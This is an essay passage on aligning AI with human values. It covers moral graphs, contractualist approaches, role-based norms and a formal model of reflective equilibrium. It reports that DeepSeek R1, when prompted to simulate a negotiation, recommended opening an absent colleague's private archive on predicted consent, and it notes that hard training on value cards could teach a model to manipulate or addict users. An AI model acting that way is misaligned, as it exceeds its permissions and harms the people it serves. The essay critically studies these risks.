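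In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and about three-quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one on the abortion question, and their method scored higher than Polis on every relevant question. The comparison is useful, but people who have just spent time with an attentive interviewer may feel better represented than people who have clicked "agree" or "disagree", however their answers are used.

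For the other headline figure, the researchers showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked, 89% said their own value had ended up in a fair position. Thinking the position fair is different from endorsing the wiser value ahead of one's own, but an appendix to the paper treats the figure as evidence of that endorsement. Someone can accept that the votes put their value below another and still think the voters were wrong, as people can after losing an election.

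The researchers also checked whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants approved cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise. But the software had chosen popular, recent cards similar to the participant's own value, which made a good fit more likely. A card that fits questions about both abortion and a riot may also have lost some of the detail that was supposed to make it useful.

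The researchers claim that the graph promotes "expert" values without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants expressed 20 distinct values, most often "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added edges from more participants, this value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

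This result is promising, because a majority vote tends to override people with unusual experience. But it concerns one value on one question, and more than three-quarters of the "experts" had expressed other values. The abstract's claim that experts' values "often" rise to the top goes beyond this evidence.

The trial also produced less agreement about abortion than it may seem to. The institute explains that people agree more when they answer the slightly more abstract question of what the chatbot should take into account. Republicans and Democrats could agree on how to talk to the girl while still disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong. A shared rule about advice may be enough for a chatbot, but a legislature would need one about abortion itself.

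When people disagreed about which of two values was wiser, the researchers left out the edge between those values. In the 2023 report, they dropped only 2 of 71 candidate edges for this reason. They expect some questions to be about power, with no balancing value to find, and would settle those by voting or by giving people separate models.

### Who supplies the reasons?

The stories about becoming wiser contain the reasons that a preference dataset leaves out. But GPT-4 writes them, and it is instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant may read a good case for moving from discipline to curiosity without seeing the case for moving back, which one could easily write. In that story, a curious boy might keep abandoning his projects until his father sees that curiosity achieves little without the discipline to finish something.

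Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model can bias the stories and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. They hope to replace the stories with accounts of changes that real users went through. In the meantime, researchers could show half the participants the story in one direction and the other half the reverse. If both groups said the person had become wiser, the edge would mainly reflect the writing. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the online announcement of the paper, similarly asked whether the team had data on how the results change when the process is varied in sensible ways.

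This matters more because Klingefjord and colleagues hope a superintelligent AI could one day add values and edges for people to check. The Meaning Alignment Institute says this would work only if the AI couldn't write good-sounding moral reasoning for whatever change it chose. The two-way test would show whether GPT-4 could already do that in simple cases.

Participants may also be asked to judge values they haven't lived by. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are hard to fake because people learn what a value directs attention to only by acting on it regularly. If so, a participant who has never acted on the second value in a story is poorly placed to judge whether it makes the first unnecessary. The researchers reply that participants largely agreed on the direction of the edges, which shows that the judgements were consistent but not that they were informed.

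The reasons may also get lost. The formal definition of a moral graph includes scenarios, contexts, participants, values and edges, but not the stories. An edge records that people thought curiosity was wiser than discipline, but not whether the change corrected an error or struck a better balance. Keeping the story with each edge, along with the objections of people who voted against it, would bring the graph much closer to what the critics of preference data asked for.

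### A participant who wanted to follow scripture

Some sincere moral commitments fit poorly with a definition of values based on what a person attends to. The researchers used a prompt to rate how ideological participants' opening answers to the abortion question were, and the paper includes an interview with the participant whose answer was rated most ideological. She said the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul and that abortion is murder.

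When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance.

Her card was called "Religious Adherence" and said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of loyalty and blessing that she hadn't mentioned, and left out the feelings of others, which she had brought up. This might be because the search for matching cards can give a participant a card written from someone else's interview.

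She approved the card only if the user was a Christian. She said that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own faith. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She refused again, and then accepted it for "fellow Christians" only. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card. The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because the project's stated goal was one model for everybody, built from values that people broadly agree on.

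The format did accommodate her religion. But no values card can record her central claim, which was about the moral status of the foetus, because that claim is true or false regardless of what she attends to when she makes decisions. In her part of the graph, participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be the wisest value. Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Someone who believes that scripture binds people whatever their conscience tells them would see this as a different religious view rather than a wiser version of hers.

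Klingefjord and colleagues reply that rules and slogans usually protect some underlying value, and that people recognise this value when they see it. They found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first answer was and how well the participant's values expressed what they cared about. This is evidence against the suspicion that the interviewer converted people against their will, but not against a gentler kind of shaping, in which people approve a reasonable summary of part of what they said and let the rest go.

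She may also have been an "expert" by the researchers' standard, since she described a time when she would have had an abortion. People who have faced the same decision can draw opposite lessons from it, and the graph can't show whose lesson is right.

The definition also admits values it should exclude. A bully could sincerely attend to moments when another person feels small, and regard this as part of living well. The format of a values card would not rule this out. The method relies on other participants refusing to call the value wise, so in a cruel enough society nothing would stop the graph from recording it as wise.

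### Training a model on the graph

The paper proposes a way to train a model but doesn't train one. The method is to identify the context of each message, look up the winning value for that context, and have people or a language model rate possible answers by how well they fit that value's card. In an example, one of the researchers played a parent whose child hates taking Ritalin, and GPT-4 looked up suitable cards and used them to reply. This shows that a capable model can follow the cards, but not that users would be better off, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know whether people would prefer a model trained this way. The institute also warns that people are likely to become less satisfied with the process once a graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

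In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. He warned that a moral graph might have to be larger than expected before it improved on existing methods. The project's final report contains no results and only refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024, with a model card but no accompanying paper. According to the model card, the developers trained it on synthetic conversations in which a language model reasoned about a user's situation, identified what was important to attend to, and wrote a reply. This training data uses the format of the values cards, but the considerations came from a language model rather than from interviews with the public. The trained model labels parts of its replies with the value behind them. In one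 example, it recommends extreme sports to someone drawn to forbidden thrills and labels the sentence with the feeling of being fully alive. Users can question these labels, but a model can learn to print a plausible label without using that value to choose its words.

Edelman and colleagues concede that structured value models are still mostly theoretical. They leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse, and whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. Better measurements may help. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations score behaviour item by item and miss how models prioritise competing values. A test of those priorities could show whether a model trained on a moral graph had learned how the graph ranks values or only the terms it uses for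 them.

The reader who commented on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* also doubted that the format produced the good replies. Klingefjord and colleagues had argued that their values are closer to what people care about, so a model is less likely to go wrong by pursuing them too hard. The reader replied that the safety came from the language model, which had learned from ordinary human text and was only mildly steered by the cards. Heavy training to score well on a card would bring back the usual problems, including an incentive to manipulate people. For example, the card for "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, and a model trained hard enough to produce those moments might learn to be addictive.

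## Can an AI act on terms that people who disagree could accept?

The moral graph has no edge between two values when people disagree about which is wiser. A chatbot still has to answer the girl who is considering an abortion, even though the woman who wanted it to follow scripture may never agree with the participants who put the girl's own choice first. *Contractualism* offers a way for such people to agree on rules even if their values differ. It holds that principles are right if people could justify them to one another or reasonably agree to them.

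### Why reasonable people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), philosopher John Rawls asked why free people who reason well go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He thought ignorance and selfishness explained only part of this disagreement. The evidence on hard questions is complex and often conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, and their experiences affect how they apply vague moral concepts. A mother whose son was groomed online and a woman whose parents read her diary may give the same worried parent different advice, even if neither has made a mistake.

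Rawls concluded that only force could keep a whole society committed to one moral or religious doctrine. He hoped instead for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Protestant may support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he doesn't want the state judging religions.

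Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, or *modus vivendi*. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe both thought that rulers should uphold the true religion. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win, and a side that became strong enough would have had no reason to keep to the terms. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the terms even when power shifts, because their own values support those terms.

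### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon proposed a test for such terms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, list three limits that Scanlon puts on reasons for rejecting a principle:

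- They are *personal*: they concern how the principle affects people, not impersonal goods.
- They are *individual*: each person objects on their own behalf, and nobody can add many small complaints together to outweigh a large one.
- They are *generic*: they appeal to what anyone in that position would have reason to want, not to one person's unusual tastes.

Scanlon's best-known example is about the second limit. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The engineers could free him at once, but this would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's.

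Under this test, the answer to the worried parent's question depends on which principles people could reasonably reject, not on the 60% of raters who preferred privacy. A teenager could reasonably reject a principle that lets parents read her messages whenever they like, since she could never confide in anyone. But a principle that always forbids it would leave a girl unprotected while an adult stranger groomed her. Perhaps parents may read the messages when there is a specific sign of serious danger, provided they tell her. A girl who loses some privacy to a false alarm would still have a complaint, but it would be weaker than the complaints against the other two principles.

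Critics object that the test's result depends mostly on how people interpret the word "reasonably". Someone has to decide what counts as serious danger and whose complaint is stronger, and people with different values will decide differently. The test is still useful because it gives them particular complaints to compare and argue about, though it helps less when the complaints are close in strength.

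Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to make the comparison computable. In their example, a home robot has to decide whether to tell a man's partner that he secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's concern for privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the robot keeps the secret. Ten more reasons of weight 2 wouldn't change the result, because the system compares reasons one at a time.

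The example illustrates the calculation but was not tested in an experiment. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that designers would usually set the weights in practice, and that people could manipulate their own. A partner who claimed a weight of 4, for example, would learn the secret. Weights based on how strongly this particular smoker feels also fit poorly with Scanlon's third limit, because a touchy person would get more privacy than an easy-going one in the same position. The robot decides in one step, so neither person hears the other's reason or can answer it.

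### Fair principles instead of true ones

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI, not to identify the true moral ones. Even if a developer discovered the true morality, many reasonable people would not believe it, so a powerful AI that enforced it would be imposing one group's doctrine on everyone else. Gabriel looks for principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. Human rights might be one source, because several moral traditions support them for their own reasons.

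Another source is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which asks people to choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. In 2023, Gabriel and other researchers tried this with about 2,500 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game where some players had better land than others. People who chose before they knew their position were more likely to have the assistant help the worst-off player. This suggests that the veil can reduce self-interest, but the players had conflicting interests rather than conflicting moralities. The woman who follows scripture could object that a veil that hides her religion removes what she thinks should decide the question.

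Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that two popular alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many settings. They also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind. A company can explain why helpfulness pleases its users without justifying the system to anyone else it affects. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow whatever principles come out of fair processes, and that these principles can vary with context.

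This moves the disagreement to what makes a process fair, which is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may think it unfair to give the opposite view the same standing as hers. Gabriel's approach is not neutral, because it assumes that people owe each other a justification. But many people who disagree about abortion accept this assumption, and accepting it is less demanding than accepting each other's religion would be.

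### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the task by asking what norms suit each AI system's social role, instead of looking for one set of principles for every system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant. The people with a stake in each role should negotiate its norms.

Students, teachers and future employers could negotiate what an AI tutor is allowed to write for the take-home exam. They wouldn't have to agree on how much a student's scholarship matters compared with her teacher's time, and the tutor wouldn't have to decide which mix of everyone's preferences to maximise.

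Under the alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject, an AI would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight it gets. To use the formula, somebody has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. The calculation would face the same practical difficulties as central economic planning. It would also give great power to whoever controlled the machine, and no company or government likely to build one has much incentive to make it impartial. Role-based norms don't require any developer to be that benevolent, because people can agree to them for mutual benefit.

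The norms also limit what an assistant may do for its own user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that respects its user's values and leaves hard choices to the user, but refuses to harm other people directly. They give the example of a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, which most users would enjoy. Adding up users' preferences would favour allowing it, whereas a negotiated norm could give copyright holders a veto.

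People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI can sometimes follow norms that people *would* agree to. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. If the effects are large, the researchers hope that the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. Agreeing on such limits seems easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. For example, drivers can share a road without having the same destination. But the daughter isn't using the parent's chatbot, so separate systems wouldn't protect her. Her case depends on norms that people negotiate on her behalf or that an AI predicts they would accept.

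### Cheaper substitutes for a negotiation

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan, 2025) develops this idea of predicted agreement. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since this is almost never possible, the paper argues that an AI should use approximations that take less effort, and put in more effort when a better answer is worth it.

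The approximations vary in two ways. An AI can watch or arrange a real negotiation, simulate one, or reuse the result of an earlier one. The negotiation can be about a single case, how much each person's welfare should count, or a general rule.

| What people settle | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The people involved meet | Predict what they would agree to | Follow a precedent |
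| Weights on each person's welfare | A public health body sets priorities | Infer how much weight an action gives someone | Apply weights set earlier |
| A general rule | A legislature debates | Ask "What if everyone did that?" | Follow the rule |

*Universalisation* means judging an action by asking "What if everyone did that?" One person who fishes with a more powerful hook may do no harm, but if everyone in town used one, the lake would run out of fish. In a 2020 study, Levine and other psychologists found that adults spontaneously judge some actions this way, and that children show a similar pattern.

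Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement x is by multiplying people's gains:

benefit(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is what one person gains compared with having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two people gains of 10 and 1 and another gives them 5 each, the first has the higher total (11 against 10), but the second has the higher product (25 against 10). Multiplying the gains therefore favours arrangements that benefit everyone.

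The AI then chooses the method with the highest expected benefit minus effort, with both measured in the same units. Suppose following a rule has an expected benefit of 5 and takes 1 unit of effort, while simulating a negotiation has an expected benefit of 6 and takes 3. The rule is better, by 4 to 3. If higher stakes make both benefits ten times larger and the effort stays the same, the simulation is better, by 57 to 49.

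### Bargaining power

The product formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, which takes as given what each person would get without a deal. Suppose Rosa and Karl can earn $100 together, and they value each dollar equally. If neither can earn anything alone, the product is highest when they get $50 each. If Karl can earn $60 alone, only the remaining $40 counts as a gain, and the formula splits it equally, so Rosa gets $20 and Karl gets $80.

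This may be fair if Karl's alternative reflects years of training, but the formula gives the same result if his family took land from Rosa's. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. That rules out threats during the bargaining, but Rosa could still accept $20 because she is poor. An AI that applied the formula accurately would reproduce existing inequality in its answer and describe the result as mutual benefit.

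Rawls's veil would hide Rosa's and Karl's bargaining positions from them, and Scanlon would ask whether Rosa could reasonably reject a principle that rewards Karl for inherited advantages. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest moving resource-rational contractualism in this direction by centring it on impartial deliberation. Levine and colleagues allow for other measures of a good agreement, including Scanlon's. These changes make the result fairer but harder to compute, because a simulation can no longer take people's alternatives as its starting point and has to include a judgement about which advantages should count.

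### Consent that nobody gave

Levine and colleagues tested their approach on the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used 130 stories to develop their prompts and another 240, about AI agents, for the test. In one of the development stories, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one while she is away and he can't reach her. In an easier story, the stranger offers him ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains.

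The researchers counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case, because everyone could benefit, and following it as correct in every easy case. They told the models to either answer directly, apply simple rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and a simulation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

All the prompts produced nearly perfect results on the easy cases about AI agents. Rule-following used little text but did badly on the hard cases. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect on both easy and hard cases but used the most text. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between, with the clearest improvement for o4-mini, the smallest model.

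The test shows that models can vary their effort when told to. It is much weaker evidence that they reached the right moral answers, because the researchers defined the right answer as the one that maximises mutual benefit. In the negotiation prompt, the researchers told the models to look for this answer and to ignore prior assumptions about rights. They also designed the hard cases so that the absent person would gain and agree, which means a model never lost marks for predicting consent from someone who would have refused. Hank's neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share of the million, but in the story Hank doesn't have to give her anything.

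In another case, an AI assistant needs an old work email to keep a project on schedule. The email is in a private archive belonging to Chloe, who is away on an urgent family trip and can't be reached. Success would mean a $1.2 million bonus pool for the team and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it answered directly or followed rules. When it simulated a negotiation, it predicted that Chloe would agree and said to open the archive.

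The prediction may well be right, but Chloe hasn't agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If someone had asked Chloe, she could have refused, or allowed the assistant to open one message while a colleague watched. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but mainly when waiting would harm the patient, and they have to answer for it afterwards. An assistant might have a similar excuse in an emergency, provided it did as little as possible and told her, but a launch deadline is a weaker excuse than a medical emergency.

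A defender can reply that simulated agreement is meant to test whether the action is justifiable to Chloe, not to bind her. But Scanlon's test would then apply to a general principle, such as one that lets assistants open private archives whenever they predict that the owner would agree. Chloe could be happy to share this email and still reject that principle, because it would make her privacy depend on a machine's guesses. The question "What if every assistant did that?" would have raised this objection, but the prompt excluded it by instructing the model to assume that its answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent.

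Models may not reason like this unless developers tell them to. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 621 cases in which GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B kept to a stable moral approach. None relied solely on *contractarianism*, the branch of the contract tradition that starts from self-interested bargaining. In a follow-up with 90 scenarios, all three models could produce contractarian reasoning when instructed. The study treats contractualism as a separate category, so the finding doesn't rule out that models reason about whether an action is justifiable to others.

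### A moderator and a slur

Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs and removes members of a minority who use slurs about themselves. Suppose a gay man posts a joke in a forum for gay users and calls himself a word that bullies once used against him. The moderator removes the post and suspends him.

The ban is a stored rule, and it works well against harassment. To simulate a negotiation, the moderator would have to consider what the man, the other forum members and the people the rule protects would say. The man could object that the platform punishes him for how he describes himself. People whom strangers abuse with the word could object to lifting the ban altogether. They might all accept an exception for people who use the word about themselves in their own community, as long as they don't aim it at anyone who objects. The moderator could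 then store this exception as a new rule instead of repeating the negotiation for every post.

Universalisation gives a less definite answer, because the result depends on how the moderator describes the action. If everyone used the word, the platform would be full of abuse, but if every gay user could use it about himself, there might be little harm. Moderators usually can't verify who is gay, though, and harassers could pretend to be. Asking for proof would create a privacy problem worse than the problem the exception was meant to solve.

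The moderator also has to notice that the case needs this much thought. Levine and colleagues instructed their models to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual *and* the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule. One joke in a forum looks like a low-stakes case, so the moderator would apply the ban. It could make the same choice thousands of times, and the group would lose its way of talking without any single decision seeming important enough to reconsider. A platform could deal with this by reviewing appeals for patterns.

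Edelman and colleagues say that contractualist reasoning could help a moderator see that such enforcement isn't justifiable to everyone, but they haven't tested a moderator that works this way. The approach has a clear advantage over a written ban because the moderator asks what the rule is for and who has reason to object. Whether the moderator reaches a good answer depends on who takes part in the imagined negotiation.

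### Who counts as a party

Some gay people hate hearing the word from anyone. An older man may associate it with being beaten up, and he belongs to the group as much as the man who made the joke. A simulation in which one imagined person represents "the gay community" would leave out one of these men's views, probably whichever is less common in the model's training data.

Levine and colleagues used a prompt instructing the model to list everyone involved in the situation. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 listed Chloe, her director, the team, the company and its clients. It didn't list employees on other teams, who also depend on assistants staying out of private archives. They weren't in the story, but a general principle about archives would affect them.

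Contractualism can't easily settle disputes about whose objections count. If the foetus is a person, as the woman who follows scripture believes, someone should object on its behalf, and that objection would be very strong. If it isn't a person, the girl's claims face no such objection. People have to decide whether the foetus is a person before they can apply the test, and that is what they disagree about. Animals and future generations raise the same difficulty.

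Even recognised parties may have claims of different strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it favours adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose two people need the last place in a housing programme, and their claims have strengths of 3 and 2. A system that always picks the stronger claim gives the second person no chance, and if many landlords use the same system, they may all reject her. A weighted lottery would give her a 40% chance. This respects her claim better, but someone still has to judge how strong each claim is.

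### Living together without agreeing

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should stop expecting moral agreement. They think much alignment research, including coherent extrapolated volition, depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time and information. They compare this assumption to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

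Leibo and colleagues prefer an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many different patches. They argue that courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise hold a society together even though its members have different values, and that AI should fit into these arrangements. They propose giving AI systems more information about their context, letting communities customise them, having them keep adapting to feedback, and having many overlapping authorities govern them. A comedy-writing assistant could then make jokes that would be out of place in technical support.

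Leibo and colleagues point to evidence that deep disagreements often survive education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to build an AI that works only if everyone eventually agrees. The evidence leaves open whether reflection can settle particular disputes, and Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and discussion may resolve some of them. Contractualism doesn't need to assume eventual agreement either, since Rawls also expected reasonable disagreement to last. He differs from Leibo and colleagues mainly in wanting each side to have a moral reason to keep to the terms.

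Community customisation would let the gay forum set its own rule on the slur while the platform continued to ban threats everywhere. This seems better than one rule for every conversation. But posts get shared outside the forum, and the joke may reach people who see the word without knowing who wrote it. Leibo and colleagues recognise that groups often assert their norms against outsiders, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Local rules leave fewer disputes for everyone to settle together, but those that remain need a rule that both communities can accept.

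Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people may follow such rules because they think the procedure is legitimate, but also because they fear punishment, benefit from the rule, or are in the habit of following it. One of their examples of coercion is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. This example is a problem for their view, because segregation was also a local convention that had lasted for decades. If the aim is to prevent destabilising conflict, it isn't obvious why the federal government should have overridden it. Scanlon's test gives a reason, since Black families could reasonably reject a principle that sent their children to separate schools because of their race.

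Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They say norms vary between communities, but researchers can rigorously study which mechanisms let people live together. Such research could show which arrangements keep the peace, but people would still need moral reasons to judge which are just.

People can keep reflecting on terms they first accepted as a truce. Rawls thought that people who first accept a constitution as a compromise may come to value its principles after living under it. Similarly, religious toleration began as a way to stop wars, and many believers later came to defend it for its own sake. The gay forum's exception could develop in the same way if moderators record the reason for it and allow people to reopen it. The older man could then argue that the moderators' reasoning leaves out people like him. If the only rule were that each forum decides for itself, his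 only choices would be to put up with the word or leave.

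## Can a machine help revise principles and judgements against each other?

When the older man asks the gay forum to reconsider its exception, the moderators can change the rule to fit his case, or keep the rule and change their judgement of his case. Philosophers' usual method for such decisions is *reflective equilibrium*, which means revising principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until they fit together. Nelson Goodman first proposed it to justify rules of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024).

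### Three rounds on confidentiality

Rawls starts from *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Suppose a developer in that position is deciding what an assistant should do with the things users tell it.

In the first round, Priya tells the family's assistant that she is planning a surprise party for her husband, and he asks it what she has been up to. The developer judges that the assistant should keep the secret and proposes a principle that would explain why: keep everything users tell you confidential.

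In the second round, a company asks to read its staff's chats with an assistant. The developer first judges that it may, because it pays for the assistant, but her principle forbids this. She then considers that staff have been asking about illnesses and a bullying manager, believing nobody else would read their chats. She keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

In the third round, a user says he is going to attack his former partner, Dana, on Friday. The principle requires silence. The developer is much more confident that someone should warn Dana than she is in the principle, so this time she changes the principle to "Keep what users tell you confidential unless someone is in serious danger, and then reveal only what is needed to protect them." She checks the earlier cases again and finds that the party is still a secret. The company might now ask to search every chat for threats,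 but the last clause rules that out.

If she stops here, she has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, between principles and judgements alone. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the *wide* version, which Rawls also favoured. It requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about people and society. She would have to ask how often an assistant mistakes a novelist's plot for a plan, and whether people stop mentioning violent thoughts once they know the assistant reports them. If there were a hundred false alarms for every real threat, she might let the assistant alert a human reviewer but not contact anyone else.

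Daniels added an *independence constraint*, under which a background theory strengthens a principle only if it has support beyond the judgements that already favour the principle. If the developer believes that warnings prevent attacks only because she already thinks the assistant should warn Dana, her belief doesn't strengthen the principle. Police records might give that belief independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the wide method "impossibly demanding" in its pure form, and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

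### Putting numbers on the method

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the core of the method into a computer model. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences and the logical links between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept, and a *theory* is a set of principles from the same pool. Three scores measure how good a combination is:

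- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply costs 1, and an implication that the person hasn't taken a view on costs 0.3.
- *Systematicity* rewards a theory for having few principles and many implications.
- *Faithfulness* measures how many of the starting commitments survive. Dropping or reversing one costs 1, and adding new ones is free.

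Each score equals 1 − x². For account and faithfulness, x is the total cost divided by the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

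The model then alternates between two adjustments. It holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory that maximizes Z, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that maximize Z. It stops when neither adjustment changes anything. This always happens eventually, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and no adjustment can lower Z.

The confidentiality example can be worked by hand. Suppose the developer starts with three judgements: keep the party secret, refuse the company, and warn Dana. The pool also contains an absolute rule (keep everything confidential) and a limited rule (keep things confidential when nobody is in danger). The absolute rule implies the limited rule and silence about Dana. The limited rule implies the judgements about the party and the company but leaves Dana's case open.

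| Result | Dana | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z if simplicity matters most | Z if faithfulness matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited rule only | No view | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| Absolute rule only | Keep quiet | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| Limited rule and a duty to warn | Warn her | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

The column for simplicity uses the weights from the examples by Beisbart and colleagues: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With these weights, the procedure picks the limited rule, drops the judgement about Dana because the rule doesn't imply it, and ends with no judgement on whether to warn her. The absolute rule would score equally well. If we swap the weights for systematicity and faithfulness, the procedure adds the duty to warn as a second principle and keeps all three judgements.

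An assistant should not end up with settled views on surprise parties and none on attempted murder. The model produces this result because it gives every judgement equal weight. Beisbart and colleagues say that it would be straightforward to give firmer commitments more weight, which would make the judgement about Dana harder to drop. But someone would then have to set those weights too. They leave open whether reflective equilibrium requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose their own. A developer who wants predictable assistants has a reason to favour simplicity, and one who distrusts general rules has a reason to favour faithfulness, so the choice of weights can itself be a matter of moral disagreement.

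Beisbart and colleagues ran simulations with seven sentences and their negations. In one case, the starting commitments contradicted each other, and the procedure dropped the one that fitted worst with the rest. Across 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95% of the stopping points had the highest possible Z for that start. In 75% of those, the theory also implied every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

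These results show that the method can be made precise and that the simple procedure usually finds the best available score, but not that the commitments improve by any standard other than Z. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the model and three variants under a much broader range of conditions. They found that the model's behaviour depends so heavily on the weights and the size of the sentence pool that they could draw no general conclusion about how well it performs.

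The model covers only narrow equilibrium, though it could include background theories as extra constraints. Its fixed pool of principles is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants help with moral thinking. The model can only choose among principles that someone has already given it, whereas the developer wrote a new clause in the third round.

### Does constitutional training already do this?

Language models can easily draft new principles, and developers already use written principles to train them. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that the training process resembles the philosophers' method of reflective equilibrium, although developers seem to have arrived at it independently. In his comparison, the text a model first learns from supplies raw moral reactions, and human ratings filter these into considered judgements. The written constitution and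 the model's learned habits serve as principles, and law, ethics and psychology as background theories.

The comparison works best for filtering and testing. Developers try to collect careful judgements, and *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, resembles a philosopher's search for counterexamples. The comparison works less well for the constitution, which Brophy lists both as a set of principles and as a background theory. A background theory needs independent support, but he acknowledges that a constitution is a set of instructions from the developer. He also accepts that a model's outputs aren't beliefs, and that the designers do any genuine reflection.

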